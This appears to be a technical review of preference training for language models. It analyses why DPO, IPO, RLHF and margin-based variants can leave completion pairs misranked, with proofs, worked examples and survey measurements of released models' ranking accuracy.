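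The equality case is a tie, which counts as correct under ranking accuracy but not under Corollary 3.3. Perfect training lowers this loss to a level that depends on the raters, but the level needed for the correct order depends on the reference model. For $c=10$ at β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.313. The optimum reaches 0.223 with α = 0.8, so the order is right, but only 0.357 with α = 0.7, so the order stays wrong.

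A training log that includes the dissenting votes shows a higher number. At α = 0.8, four labels in five have a loss of 0.223 at the optimum and the fifth has a loss of $-\log 0.2=1.609$. The average is

$$0.8\times0.223+0.2\times1.609=0.500.$$

No policy can achieve a lower average loss over votes drawn at this rate. This floor is 0.611 at α = 0.7 and 0.325 at α = 0.9. For a dataset of varied pairs, the floor is the average of the pairs' floors.

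If every pair in a large dataset has α = 0.8 and carries one rater's label, a training loss well below 0.500 means that the policy is fitting individual labels, including those of raters who disagreed with the majority. A policy that ranks every pair as the majority does would agree with only about 80 per cent of these labels, so a training accuracy of 95 per cent would mean that the policy had memorised many of the dissenting labels.

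The floor on the loss disappears if the dataset records only the majority's preference for each pair, because the training data then contains no dissenting votes. A very low loss on such a dataset does not indicate that the model has memorised dissenting votes, though the model is still more certain than the raters were. A developer needs to know how the labels were made, as well as β and the reference log-ratios, to interpret a loss of 0.3.

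### One label per pair

If each pair of completions has a single label, or if only the majority's verdict is recorded, the observed preference rate is 1 and the DPO loss has no finite optimum. With enough training, an expressive enough policy therefore corrects any finite reference error, whatever the value of β.

Chen and colleagues warn against confusing this case with true unanimity. An infinite log-ratio would be correct if everyone preferred $y_w$, but when the label comes from a single rater, it results from having too few votes. If 80% of people prefer one completion in each pair, a fifth of single-rater labels will name the other completion as $y_w$. Training to the limit corrects the reference model's errors on the remaining pairs, but it puts the mislabeled ones in the minority's order, even where the reference model agreed with the majority.

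Azar and colleagues show why the KL penalty fails to prevent this. They write preference training as the maximisation of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers the policy's completion $y$ to a rival $y'$, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function that determines how much each preference probability is worth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and RLHF correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This function makes an improvement from 0.99 to 0.9933 worth as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6, and it is infinite at $q=1$. The penalty, by contrast, stays finite. Putting all the probability on $y_w$ costs τ times $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, so no finite τ can outweigh an infinite reward.

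They also tested this on a toy problem with three possible answers, A, B and C, and one recorded comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained a three-parameter policy for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO converged to always choosing A at every value of τ they tried, even though the three comparisons could easily have come out the same way if the true preferences had been mild.

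RLHF has the same ideal optimum but is less vulnerable to this problem in practice, according to Azar and colleagues. Its separate reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous data, but developers regularise reward models, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Developers can still stop training early, but then how far the model moves from the reference model depends partly on the amount of training, not only on β.

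IPO corresponds to $\Psi(q)=q$, which restores the restraint. If the reference model gives the only two possible answers equal probability and every rater prefers the first, DPO's optimum always gives the first answer. IPO's optimum gives it with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.622 at τ = 1 and 0.512 at τ = 10. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss keeps the ratio of two completions' probabilities near its reference value, but doesn't keep each probability near its own reference value.

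The restraint has a cost in ranking. Averaging the IPO loss over votes with preference rate α gives

$$m^*_{\text{IPO}}=-c+\frac{\alpha-\tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

Under IPO, even unanimous raters can raise $m$ by only $1/(2\tau)$, the fixed target in the loss, so no amount of preference data can correct a larger reference error. Under DPO, a strong enough majority can correct any finite error. This helps when the majority is real, but it also causes the overfitting when the apparent majority is a single vote.

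### What the theorem assumes

With only two completions per prompt, the Bradley–Terry model can fit any preference rate α strictly between 0 and 1, using a reward difference of $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. The model can fail to fit once there are three completions. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer C to A. If each comparison is equally common, the best-fitting rewards are equal by symmetry, so the optimum leaves the reference model's log-ratios unchanged. Under Theorem 3.1, $m$ would instead rise by 13.9 on every pair at β = 0.1. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite, but the formula in terms of α no longer holds.

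The assumption about expressiveness is stronger, since it amounts to letting the policy set each completion's probability separately, whereas real language models share parameters across completions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case in which shared parameters alone cause a wrong order. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so its only ranking errors are ties.

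Most of the comparisons in the data are between A and C. To fit them, DPO sets θ close to $1/\beta$, which raises A and necessarily lowers B. The policy therefore ranks A above B, although raters prefer B and the data contain no sampling error. Under Theorem 3.1, B would have ranked above A.

The remaining assumption is that training reaches the optimum exactly. The theorem locates the optimum but doesn't show how close a training run gets to it. A run can stop while the pair is still misranked, even if the optimum would rank it correctly.

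### Defect or compromise

Chen and colleagues see low ranking accuracy as a sign of "fundamental flaws" in RLHF and DPO. Yuan and colleagues make a narrower criticism, describing "premature satisfaction" while accepting that the tie to the reference model usefully limits drift. Both criticisms assume that training should produce the correct order.

Theorem 3.1 can also be read as a Bayesian update, following Korbak and colleagues' account. In Bayesian inference, the log-odds of the prior and of the evidence add up to the log-odds of the updated belief. Here the prior log-odds are $-c$, the evidence is the raters' preferences, and the factor $1/\beta$ sets the weight of the evidence. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds count as if ten independent witnesses had each reported them. If α = 0.8, the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. That outweighs a reference model that favours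 $y_l$ by 22,000 to one, but not one that favours it by $10^{13}$ to one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the general pattern that a strong KL penalty leads to a modest update.

Removing the prior would not give a better model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the known result that, without the KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best completion and ignores minority preferences. That policy would give the same answer to a prompt every time, but its ranking accuracy would be 100 per cent, because every other completion has zero probability and ties count as correct.

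The Bayesian account is less convincing when it treats the prior as a belief about which reply is better. The reference model's log-ratio compares how likely the model is to produce two particular strings, and this depends heavily on their length. In the VPN pair, the rejected reply is only "You're welcome.", and the reference model gives it so much more probability that the optimum at β = 0.1 ranks the pair correctly only if fewer than about one rater in $10^{20}$ prefers it.

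Misranking such a pair may do little harm, however. Suppose the reference model gives a curt reply a probability of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally among a million helpful paragraphs. It then ranks the curt reply above every paragraph, with $c=9.2$. If 70 per cent of raters prefer each paragraph to the curt reply, the optimal model at β = 0.1 still gives the curt reply about twice the probability of each paragraph, so its ranking accuracy on these pairs is zero. But it would write the curt reply only about once in 470,000 attempts.

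There is therefore a strong case that the misranking is intended when many good completions share the probability. The case is weaker when the rejected completion is harmful in itself and has to be rare, or when a developer uses the policy's probabilities to choose between two given answers. The compromise is also somewhat arbitrary, because developers usually tune β for the whole model's performance, and the same β applies whether or not the reference model is reliable on a given pair. If α is below $\sigma(\beta c)$, better optimisation of the same objective on the true preference rates won't correct the order, so the developer has to change β, the reference model or the objective.

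## Proofs about restricted model classes: what a small excess loss shows

A real language model cannot set the probability of each completion separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. The lowest loss it can reach therefore depends on the model as well as on the raters, and nobody knows it in advance. A developer sees only that the loss falls and then levels off. Even if it levels off close to the lowest value the model can reach, the model may still rank some pairs in the wrong order.

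In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue that a model with a small excess loss may still rank completions incorrectly, and that a loss needs a built-in margin to guarantee correct ranking. Their central proof is sound, but they claim more in their summary than the proof shows. Gopalan and colleagues analyse another cause of misordering, which can occur even when the loss is as low as the model can get it.

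### Surrogate losses and consistency

Training cannot directly minimise the share of misordered pairs, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every pair's order unchanged and the gradient is therefore zero. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function $\Phi(s)$ that falls as $s$, the score of $y_w$ minus the score of $y_l$, rises. In DPO, $s=m+c$ and $\Phi(s)=\log(1+e^{-\beta s})$.

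The excess loss of a model is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in its class can reach. Excess ranking error is the same difference for the share of misordered pairs. A surrogate loss is consistent for a class if driving the excess loss to zero also drives the excess ranking error to zero. A consistency bound puts this in numbers:

$$\text{excess ranking error}\;\le\;\Gamma(\text{excess loss}),$$

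where Γ is a non-decreasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. Classical results of this kind assume a class that contains every possible scoring function. Mohri and Zhong ask what remains for restricted classes such as neural networks.

### A pair that no model can separate

**Theorem 4.3.** Suppose that a class of models meets three conditions:

- It contains the model that gives every completion a score of zero.
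- For any pair, and for either order, it contains a model that puts the pair in that order.
- For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a pair whose scores no model in the class can separate by ε or more.

Then any non-decreasing Γ that is continuous at zero and satisfies the bound for every model and dataset has $\Gamma(0)\ge 1$.

*Proof.* Let the dataset consist of one pair of the third kind, with unanimous raters. Every model's loss lies between $\Phi(\varepsilon)$ and $\Phi(-\varepsilon)$. The zero model has loss $\Phi(0)$, so its excess loss is at most $\Phi(0)-\Phi(\varepsilon)$, which for DPO is at most $\beta\varepsilon/2$. It ties the two completions, and the proof counts this tie as an error. Some model in the class orders the pair correctly, so the zero model's excess ranking error is 1. Hence $\Gamma(\beta\varepsilon/2)\ge 1$ for every ε, and letting ε shrink gives $\Gamma(0)\ge 1$.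 ∎

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound with $\Gamma(0)\ge 1$ gives no information. If β = 0.1 and the class can separate a pair by at most 0.5, every model has a loss between 0.668 and 0.718 on that pair. A model with an excess loss of 0.03 misorders the pair, even though such a small excess looks like nearly perfect training.

The proof relies on Mohri and Zhong's convention for ties. They set the sign of zero to +1 and list the pair so that a tie counts as wrong, whereas ranking accuracy counts a tie as correct. The result holds under either convention because, by the second condition, the class also contains a model that strictly misorders the pair. That model's excess loss is below $\Phi(-\varepsilon)-\Phi(\varepsilon)=\beta\varepsilon$, which also shrinks to zero.

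The abstract of *Mind the Gap* claims more than the theorem proves: "Minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high." In the proof, the excess loss goes to zero while the loss itself stays near log 2. Mohri and Zhong also write that a model can "cheat" by shrinking its score differences, but a model that shrinks them all to zero has a loss of 0.693, the same as before training. Their inequality (8), which at zero margin is the same Markov bound, contradicts the abstract because it implies that a loss near zero guarantees the reward order on nearly every pair.

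It is also doubtful that a language model meets all three conditions. Every model has a maximum context length and a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many pairs. If for each of the thresholds 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on there is a pair that the class cannot separate by that much, the same pair must recur at infinitely many thresholds. No model in the class then separates that pair at all, which contradicts the second condition. A class whose scores can grow without limit also fails the third condition, because any non-zero difference eventually exceeds ε as the scores grow. Neither objection affects the result for a fixed ε, which applies to models that can change only a little on some pairs, for example because developers train few parameters or stop early.

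The theorem is about scores, which in DPO are implicit rewards, and the zero model is the untrained copy of the reference model. But the policy's own probabilities also depend on $c$. If the class can move $m+c$ by at most 0.5 on a pair, $m$ stays within 0.5 of $-c$. Every policy in the class, including the one with the lowest loss, then ranks the pair wrongly when $c=10$ and correctly when $c=-10$. When training can barely change $m$ on a pair, the policy keeps the reference model's probability order unless the reference model gave the two completions nearly equal probabilities.

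### Guarantees for separated scores and for finite data

Consistency returns if tiny score differences are impossible. Suppose that every model in the class separates every pair by at least γ, and that for each pair the class contains models with differences of exactly γ and −γ. Corollary 5.2 then gives, for DPO,

$$\text{excess ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\times\text{excess loss},$$

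provided that a single model can be best on all pairs at once. The coefficient comes from one pair with preference rate $\alpha>\tfrac12$. A model that misorders it has $s\le-\gamma$ and a loss of at least $\alpha\Phi(-\gamma)+(1-\alpha)\Phi(\gamma)$. The model with $s=\gamma$ has a loss of $\alpha\Phi(\gamma)+(1-\alpha)\Phi(-\gamma)$. The gap between them is $(2\alpha-1)\big(\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)\big)$, or $(2\alpha-1)\beta\gamma$, and misordering the pair costs $2\alpha-1$ in ranking error. With β = 0.1 and γ = 5, an excess loss of 0.05 therefore limits the excess ranking error to 10 per cent.

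Mohri and Zhong give a topological reason why neural networks do not meet the condition. If a continuous model prefers $y$ for one prompt and $y'$ for another, and the input can move smoothly between the two prompts, the score difference must be zero somewhere in between. Decision trees and networks with quantised outputs can avoid this. A simpler obstacle for DPO is that the policy gives every completion an implicit reward of zero before training, so any class that contains this starting policy violates the condition on every pair.

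Theorem 5.5 instead assumes a finite set of pairs with labels that never conflict, and a model whose logits (unnormalised log-probabilities, here of whole completions) are higher for $y_w$ than for $y_l$ on every pair. It also assumes that multiplying all the logits by a positive number α gives another model in the class. If the smallest gap between the two logits in a pair is δ, the scaled model has $m\ge\alpha\delta$ on every pair, so as α grows the reward margins grow without limit and the loss goes to zero. Because the dataset is finite, a model with a low enough average loss ranks every pair correctly, by both reward and probability.

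Scaling a language model's logits isn't enough to satisfy the scaling assumption. The logits are for single tokens, and multiplying them by a constant doesn't generally multiply the log-ratio between two completions by that constant. Suppose that $y_w$ has token probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9, and $y_l$ has 0.5 and 0.2, where 0.2 is the highest probability at that step. The model gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.405 and $y_l$ one of 0.10. Scaling up the logits concentrates probability on the most probable token at each step. Those are the tokens in $y_l$, so its probability tends to 1 and that of $y_w$ tends to 0. A large network may still be able to fit all the pairs by changing its parameters in other ways, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

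### Building the margin into the loss

Since the scores of a network cannot all stay apart, Mohri and Zhong put the margin into the loss. They replace $\Phi(s)$ with $\Phi(s-\gamma)$, so that a correctly ordered pair still has a substantial loss until its score difference passes γ. A misordered pair has $s\le 0$ and hence a shifted loss of at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$. Averaging over the dataset gives inequality (8):

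$$\text{share misordered}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average shifted loss}}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

Theorem 6.2 restates this in terms of excess loss. The excess ranking error is at most the excess shifted loss divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$, plus a term $\mathcal{A}_\gamma$, the margin approximation gap, which measures how far the class falls short of the margin even at its best. (As before, this form assumes that one model can be best on all pairs at once.)

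The theorem is useful only if that extra term is small. With β = 0.1 and a margin of γ = 10, $\mathcal{A}_\gamma$ is at least 0.97 on the pair that no model can separate by more than 0.5. The bound then allows a ranking error of 97 per cent even at zero excess loss, so the shifted loss gives no useful guarantee in the case that motivated it. The paper also claims that a margin is "necessary", but the proofs don't establish this, because inequality (8) already holds without one.

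A margin can even weaken the guarantee. Suppose that a model orders every pair correctly, with a score difference of 5 on each, and that the class cannot go higher. With β = 1, inequality (8) then gives these upper limits on the share of misordered pairs, whose true value is zero:

| Loss | No margin | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.0% | 50% | 95% |
| Squared hinge, $\max(0,1-s)^2$ | 0% | 30% | 90% |
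| Cubic hinge, $\max(0,1-s)^3$ | 0% | 16% | 86% |

Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile, where capacity $K$ is the largest score difference that the class can produce. For a hinge loss of degree $k$ and a margin above $K$, it equals $\big(1-\frac{K}{1+\gamma}\big)^k$. They correctly conclude that, at a given margin, the cubic loss gives a tighter limit than the squared loss, which gives a tighter one than DPO's loss. They also write that the profile of the hinge losses decays to zero for large margins, but their formula rises to 1. For the logistic loss, they derive a best margin of roughly $K+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\epsilon}{\beta K}$, where $\epsilon$ is the excess loss. With $K=20$, $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, this is about 14, which is below the capacity of 20.

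Mohri and Zhong tested the order of the losses on Anthropic's dialogues with a margin of 1, training only a small low-rank adapter (LoRA, a set of added weights that leaves the original network frozen). After 550 steps, average accuracy over five runs was 71.6 per cent for DPO, 94.5 for IPO and 99.7 for the cubic hinge. They do not state whether they measured accuracy on the training pairs. The cubic hinge's near-perfect agreement with human labels suggests that they did, because some of those labels contradict what most people would choose. If so, the experiment shows how fast each loss fits its labels, but little about whether most raters would endorse the fitted ranking.

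### Margins scaled by meaning

A fixed margin demands the same separation from two paraphrases as from two opposite answers. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), the method that Mohri and Zhong propose, sets the margin in proportion to a distance $\Delta(y_w,y_l)$ between the completions, for example the cosine distance between their text embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)-\tau\Delta(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

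Here β multiplies the log-probabilities but not the margin, whereas in the paper's general definition of the logistic loss it multiplies both. The proof of Theorem 5.5 also puts β inside the score, so applying the general loss to that score would include β twice. A margin of 1 can therefore mean one unit of reward or one unit of log-probability, which differ by a factor of ten at β = 0.1.

For ranking by probability, the margin acts like a small correction to the reference model. Setting $m=0$ shows that the policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when the SA-DPO loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c-\tau\Delta)$. This is the DPO threshold for a pair whose reference log-ratio is lower by $\tau\Delta/\beta$. In the main experiments, β was 1 and the margin averaged 0.7, so the average correction was also 0.7. Reference errors of 10 or more are common enough that a correction of this size leaves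 most of the problem unsolved.

Those experiments compared DPO, SA-DPO and SimPO, which has a fixed margin. One set of runs trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and another trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DPO-Mix-7k, a collection from the company Argilla. Mohri and Zhong split the test pairs at the median distance into distinct and ambiguous ones, and averaged over five runs:

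| Percentage of test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, distinct pairs in the right order | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama, ambiguous pairs | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, distinct pairs | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen, ambiguous pairs | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen, pairs that meet the target margin | 58.0 | 63.0 | 72.3 |

The gains are mostly about two points, except on the most ambiguous pairs. Under the paper's definition of a score, the accuracies for DPO and SA-DPO are based on implicit rewards, so they don't show how often the policies' own probabilities are in the right order. The last row is hard to interpret because DPO's loss contains no margin to meet, and SA-DPO requires smaller margins on similar pairs, which makes its target easier if the count used each method's own margin.

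On 200 prompts, the automatic judge PairRM ranked answers from the SA-DPO version of Qwen above those from the DPO version 58.5 per cent of the time. If each prompt gave one verdict, SA-DPO won 117 comparisons and lost 83, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate is about 52 to 65 per cent. SA-DPO probably does better by this judge's standard, but how much better is uncertain.

A smaller experiment fits the theory poorly. Mohri and Zhong made 100 pairs of near-synonyms and trained Llama-3-8B on them five times. DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO reached 0.003, which they attribute to SA-DPO's relaxed margin. But for the same policy, SA-DPO's loss can never be lower than DPO's, because its margin is never negative, so something else about the training runs must explain the gap in loss. SA-DPO also ended with a larger reward difference between the synonyms, 6.32 against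 1.70, although it was meant to avoid forcing apart the rewards of such pairs.

### When the pairs compete for the same parameters

The discussion so far has treated each pair separately. When pairs share parameters, a model class may be able to fit any single pair but not all of them together. Mohri and Zhong's bounds account for this with a minimizability gap, the lowest average loss that one model can reach minus the average of the lowest losses reachable on each pair separately. The gap is zero if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward belongs to the class. Otherwise it can be large, and the bounds add it to the excess loss.

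Gopalan and colleagues describe what DPO does in that situation. Their Proposition 1 shows that the DPO optimum minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{raters}}\,\|\,p_{\text{policy}}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons of a pair and each $p$ is the probability that the first completion wins, according to the raters or to the policy's implicit rewards. If no policy in the class fits every pair, the pairs that the dataset compares most often have the most influence.

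Their proof that this can reverse an order, Proposition 3, is the one-parameter example in which answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The loss is convex in θ, and its slope at the starting point θ = 0 is proportional to

$$-0.231\,n_{AC}+0.462\,n_{AB}+0.381\,n_{BC}.$$

DPO moves θ above zero, and so ranks A above B, exactly when $n_{AC}>2\,n_{AB}+1.65\,n_{BC}$. If each pair is compared equally often, this condition fails and DPO orders A and B correctly. If 80 per cent of the comparisons are between A and C and each of the other two pairs gets 10 per cent, the optimum at β = 0.1 is θ = 3.1. The policy then gives A a probability of 96 per cent and B 0.2 per cent, and the expected reward falls from 2 under the uniform starting policy to 1.96.

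In this example, the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.677, the lowest value the class can reach, so the excess loss is zero. A policy free to set each probability separately would reach 0.560, and the difference of 0.117 is the minimizability gap. A developer reading the training log would see that the loss had converged but would not see this gap.

A reference model with θ = −1 starts with the right order, making B about 7 times as probable as A. Training on the same data again raises θ by 3.1, and the trained policy makes A about 70 times as probable as B. Perfect training on true preference rates can therefore reverse a correct order when parameters are shared. Theorem 3.1 rules this out for unrestricted policies.

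Whether this counts as a failure depends on the measure. RLHF with the correct reward always chooses a θ below zero here, because that raises the expected reward, but no value of θ ranks all three pairs correctly, because C always lies between A and B:

| Pair | Share of comparisons | Raters who prefer the better answer | DPO (θ above 0) | RLHF (θ below 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better than C | 80% | 73% | right | wrong |
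| B better than A | 10% | 73% | wrong | right |
| B better than C | 10% | 88% | wrong | right |

DPO has a ranking accuracy of 80 per cent over the comparisons in the dataset, and RLHF has a ranking accuracy of 20 per cent. RLHF still gives users better answers than DPO because it favours B, the best of the three.

### AuxDPO, a proposed repair

Gopalan and colleagues want direct training to reach the RLHF solution. Their method, AuxDPO, adds a separate trainable number to the implicit reward of each completion in the training data. These numbers can account for the part of the raters' preferences that the policy cannot represent. A penalty restricts them to combinations that would leave the RLHF optimum almost unchanged when β is large.

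In the three-answer example, the restriction allows any additions that are equal for A and B. Fitting the rewards 2, 3 and 1 then requires an addition of 2.5 for A and B, an addition of 1 for C, and a θ of $-0.5/\beta$, however many comparisons each pair has. The total loss drops to 0.560, the lowest an unrestricted policy can reach. The policy ranks B first, but it still ranks C above A, even though A has the higher reward. A low AuxDPO loss is therefore weaker evidence about ranking than a low DPO loss, because the low loss may be due to the auxiliary numbers rather than the policy.

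AuxDPO's measured gains are still large. Gopalan and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench 2, counting a pair as correct when the model gave the better completion the higher log-probability. Relative to the base model, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 32 per cent with AuxDPO and 14 per cent with DPO. Qwen3-0.6B improved by 18 per cent with AuxDPO and got 8 per cent worse with DPO. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's generated answers that were correct rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 per cent with DPO and 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. When only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, AuxDPO performed significantly better than DPO. This fits the diagnosis of limited capacity, though AuxDPO also helped when every parameter was trainable.

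### Limited policies and limited reward models

The comparison with RLHF so far assumes a correct reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop that assumption and ask how each method does when the policy class, the reward class or both are too small. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure the expected true reward minus the KL penalty:

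| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too small |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the ideal policy** | Both methods reach the ideal policy | DPO reaches it, RLHF may not |
| **Policy class too small** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may be better |

The three-answer example belongs in the lower left cell. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy during training, doesn't necessarily help there, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective. In the lower right cell, the two methods do equally well if the reward and policy classes can express exactly the same rewards, and online DPO can then beat both.

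Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using a second model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and worse when the reward model was limited. RLHF also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to the weakness of that particular reward model.

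They also give a reason to expect that the policy will be the bottleneck. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. For an answer of two tokens $a$ and $b$, the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of $a$ by $e^{q(a)/\beta}$, where

$$q(a)=\beta\log\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{r(a,b)/\beta}.$$

The policy must therefore represent both the reward and everything the reference model might write next. Even when the reward depends on only a few features of the text, the policy's target can depend on very many.

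DPO can need more data, as well as more capacity, than a separate reward model. In a two-token task where the reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features, Shi and colleagues prove that the squared error of a reward model can shrink like $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=1000$, the first numerator is about 69 and the second is 1000, ignoring constants. The proof covers only this constructed task and an estimator that exploits the sparse reward. In their GPT-2 experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, even though every model reached at least 85 per cent accuracy on its training data.

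## Measurements of released models: how often they rank pairs correctly

The proofs show that models with the same training loss can rank every pair correctly or none, so only measurement can show how often real models get the order wrong. The widest published survey appears to be by Chen and colleagues, who scored 14 open models, nearly all from 2023 and early 2024.

Ten of the 14 models could serve as reference models. GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo were only pre-trained, while Vicuna, Tülu 2 and Zephyr SFT were also fine-tuned. The other four were trained on preferences: Zephyr DPO, Tülu 2 DPO, Llama 2 Chat and the instruction-tuned Gemma. All except GPT-2 and Pythia have about 7 billion parameters.

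Six datasets supplied the completions:

- HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogues, here only those about helpfulness.
- Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, in which models wrote both answers.
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), pairs of Reddit comments. The preferred one got more upvotes although its author posted it later.
- StackExchange Preferences, answers ordered by upvotes and by whether the asker accepted them.
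- UltraFeedback, with four models' answers to each prompt and GPT-4 as the judge.
- The AlpacaFarm validation set, with several human votes on each pair.

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples at random from each. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three points. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage in each group of models, excluding pairs on which the AlpacaFarm raters tied.

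| Dataset and split | Chance | Reference models, ranking accuracy | Reference models, length-normalised | Preference-tuned, ranking accuracy | Preference-tuned, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 50 | 45.5–46.7 | 49.5–52.9 | 46.1–46.7 | 50.9–52.5 |
| SHP, test | 50 | 23.4–24.8 | 40.6–44.9 | 23.1–24.2 | 42.5–45.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | 50 | 40.2–42.1 | 49.8–54.5 | 39.1–42.1 | 53.4–55.6 |
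| Synthetic Instruct, training | 50 | 65.9–78.9 | 81.5–94.3 | 75.4–79.6 | 56.6–95.1 |
| StackExchange, training | varies | 12.7–22.6 | 28.3–33.2 | 12.8–22.3 | 32.1–33.0 |
| UltraFeedback, training | 4.2 | 1.3–1.7 | 2.1–2.9 | 1.2–1.8 | 2.5–3.5 |

The last two rows come from a harder test, in which prompts can have more than two answers and a model is counted correct only if it ranks all of them in the right order. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random guess is right 4.2 per cent of the time. StackExchange questions have different numbers of answers, so a random guess is right half the time for some questions and much less often for others.

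The survey's main finding is that preference-tuned models score below 60 per cent on common datasets, and Chen and colleagues name UltraFeedback as one of those datasets. A model could order nine in ten UltraFeedback pairs correctly and still get the whole order right for fewer than 60 per cent of prompts.

Even so, all 14 models do worse than chance on UltraFeedback. Length probably explains some of this, and ties may too, because a model's strict order can't match a ranking in which GPT-4 gave two answers the same score. The Llama-3-8B model that Yuan and colleagues trained with SimPO ranked about 55 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. That model is newer and the test is easier, but the result suggests that the exact-order figures exaggerate how badly models rank pairs from this dataset.

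### When a reference model already has the order right

Reference models do well on only one dataset, Synthetic Instruct. Those with 7 billion parameters reach a length-normalised accuracy of 92 to 94 per cent, and even GPT-2 reaches 81.5 per cent. On HH-RLHF, GPT-2 scores 49.9 per cent and none of the larger reference models scores above 53. A better language model ranks pairs more accurately only if the preferred answers are also the more predictable ones.

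One likely reason for the difference is who wrote the completions. All the HH-RLHF replies come from closely related Anthropic models: a model with 52 billion parameters, the same model with a reward model choosing among its samples, and versions trained by RLHF. Both replies in a pair are usually fluent and similar in style, so a language model has little to tell them apart by. Synthetic Instruct's full name suggests that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, wrote some of its completions. If a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, they would be much better than the rejected ones throughout the dataset, and any competent language model would assign the weaker text a lower probability.

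Some labels are also clearer than others. In one HH-RLHF dialogue, a user wants to put heavy things inside a piano to spoil its tuning. The preferred reply begins "Just call it a dumpster fire piano", and the rejected one offers suggestions but warns about damage. Pythia-2.8B ranks the rejected reply slightly higher, as many people would. On SHP and StackExchange, votes depend on things outside the text, such as how many people saw an answer.

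Chen and colleagues argue that the pairs with the most negative reference log-ratios, which the reference model ranks correctly by the widest margins, have unusually clear labels. Their printed examples don't support this well. In the most extreme one, $c=-675.9$ and the rejected reply is "What is a twice-baked potato?" That reply has fewer than ten tokens, so Pythia would have to give them an average probability below $10^{-29}$. No ordinary language model gives probabilities that low, so the number probably belongs to some other text.

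Because preferred answers tend to be longer, ranking accuracy is lower than length-normalised accuracy by about 5 points on HH-RLHF, 12 on AlpacaFarm and 20 on the SHP test set. On SHP, always picking the less probable comment would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

Dividing by length doesn't produce a neutral measure either. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that longer responses tend to have a higher average log-probability per token. The rank correlation between length and this average was 0.59 for a model trained with DPO and 0.34 for one trained with SimPO. The fine-tuned model that both started from had a correlation similar to the SimPO model's. So length-normalised ranking accuracy somewhat favours long preferred answers, whereas the unnormalised version penalises them. Accuracy on Synthetic Instruct is well above chance on both measures, so length alone can't explain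 it.

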